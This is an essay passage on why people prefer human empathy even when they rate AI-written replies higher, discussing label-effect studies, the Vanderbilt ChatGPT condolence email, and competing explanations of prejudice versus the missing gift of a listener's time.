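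Outside a laboratory, people usually choose whom to tell, so Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, repeatedly let participants choose between a human reply and an AI's, both truthfully labelled. GPT-4o wrote the AI's replies in three of the four studies. In one scenario, the participant goes to tell their father how much they care about him and finds that he has died in his sleep. In three studies with 152, 196 and 195 people, participants chose the human 57, 58 and 62 per cent of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by almost a point on a seven-point scale when undergraduate assistants had written the human replies. The third study reused GPT-4's replies and the better human ones from Ovsyannikova and colleagues, and the AI's lead in making people feel heard fell to 0.21.

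In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives, and 140 returned to read one or two replies. They had chosen a human 58 per cent of the time, and the AI's replies scored 0.26 higher for making them feel heard. The human replies came from strangers on the internet, so the study doesn't show how a chatbot would compare with a sister or an old friend. Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments with more capable ones, which may write better replies, but that wouldn't by itself remove the effect of the label.

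A speaker's feeling of being heard is good evidence that a reply comforted them, but it tells us almost nothing about what the listener understood. ELIZA's users sometimes felt heard, even though the program treated "is dead" and "was hiding" alike. A friend can also understand a loss completely but think of nothing to say, leaving the mourner feeling alone. To find out whether GPT-4o had understood the father's death, a researcher would have to test GPT-4o itself, for example by asking it what the son could no longer do.

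### The Vanderbilt email

On 13 February 2023 a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University and wounded five others. Three days later, the office for equity, diversity and inclusion at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College in Tennessee emailed students about the shooting and urged them to look after one another and build an inclusive community. A line at the bottom credited ChatGPT as the source of a paraphrase.

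Students were furious. One, whose sister attended Michigan State, told the student newspaper there was a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community because the senders couldn't be bothered to reflect on it themselves. An associate dean apologised the next day and called the use of ChatGPT poor judgement.

The email referred to "shootings" in Michigan, although there had been one attack, and included a lot about inclusion for a message about three deaths. But universities often send bland condolences, and this email would probably have drawn little comment without its last line.

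A condolence tells mourners that the sender has taken in their loss, and the line about ChatGPT made the students doubt that anybody had. Borrowed words alone can't explain their objection, because people have long sent sympathy cards with verses written by somebody at the card company. Someone who buys a card has still thought of the bereaved family and chosen it for them.

A defender of the deans could point out that officials often sign letters that an assistant drafted, and few people call this sick. An official who reads the draft with care and means it can stand behind it, and a dean could do the same with a draft by ChatGPT. This suggests that some of the anger was about AI in particular. But a human assistant would have had to think about the dead students for half an hour to write the letter, so even a dean who signed it carelessly would have sent something that a person had thought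 about.

### Prejudice or a missing gift

One of the two main explanations of why the label matters is that people are prejudiced against machines and will get over it. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024) argues along these lines against the psychologist Anat Perry, who had written that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy. Some people distrust psychologists and avoid therapy that would help them, but this doesn't make therapy worthless. Attitudes also change. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers tried to change how participants saw an algorithm by telling them it had caring motives, manipulative motives or none.

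According to the second explanation, people learn from the label that something is missing. A friend who listens has limited time, could have been doing something else, and will also lose people and die. On this view, that time and choice are part of what the friend gives, and a program has neither. The experiment with motives also fits this explanation, since telling people that an algorithm cares would have little point unless it mattered to them whether a listener cares.

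The evidence is mixed. In the study of medical advice, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability as much as ratings of empathy. A listener's mortality doesn't affect whether advice about a rash is reliable, so this looks more like general distrust of AI. But Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised sharing feelings and caring, and that people often preferred waiting for a human reply over an immediate one from an AI. General distrust wouldn't obviously produce these results.

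Wenger and colleagues found that the more effort people thought had gone into a reply, the more heard they felt, as one would expect if effort is part of what a listener gives. But participants also thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, which is awkward for the second explanation. They may have been judging the AI as if it were a person who had written that much. If so, they weren't thinking about what anyone had given up to write the reply.

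If the label effect is prejudice, it should shrink as people get used to chatbots and be smallest among those who use them most. It should also be about as large for advice on a tax return as for a reply to news of a death. If the effect instead comes from learning that no one gave anything in writing the reply, it should persist among experienced users who know how good the replies are, and be largest where people most want company. Human replies should then also lose value when readers learn that the writer gave little.

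Researchers could test this last prediction by showing mourners the same letter under four labels: a stranger who volunteered to write, a clerk who had to write forty such letters that day, someone who had also lost a brother, and a chatbot. If the clerk's letter comforted people no more than the chatbot's, time and choice would explain most of the effect. If the clerk's letter did nearly as well as the volunteer's, and only the chatbot's did badly, prejudice against chatbots would be more likely. An advantage for the bereaved writer would suggest that shared loss matters too. If the effect faded over time, that wouldn't prove mourners had been wrong to mind getting a chatbot's letter, because people can also get used to having less.

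Mourners who have used chatbots give reasons on both sides of the question. In 2023 Anna Xygkou and colleagues published interviews with ten bereaved people who had used chatbots, some as a listener and some to simulate the person who had died. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot* (2026) examined a program for coping with stress. One participant disliked "the fact that it was not a real person", whatever it wrote, while another found a message kind despite knowing it was automated.

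A 20-year-old man whose father had died gave a more unusual reason in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (2025). He said that ChatGPT had seemed to care about his loss, although he sensed that no real human was behind the messages, and that he had opened up more because he didn't feel he "was being a burden". Telling a friend about a death takes up the friend's evening. On the second explanation, that evening is much of what the friend has to offer, and this man was relieved not to ask for it.
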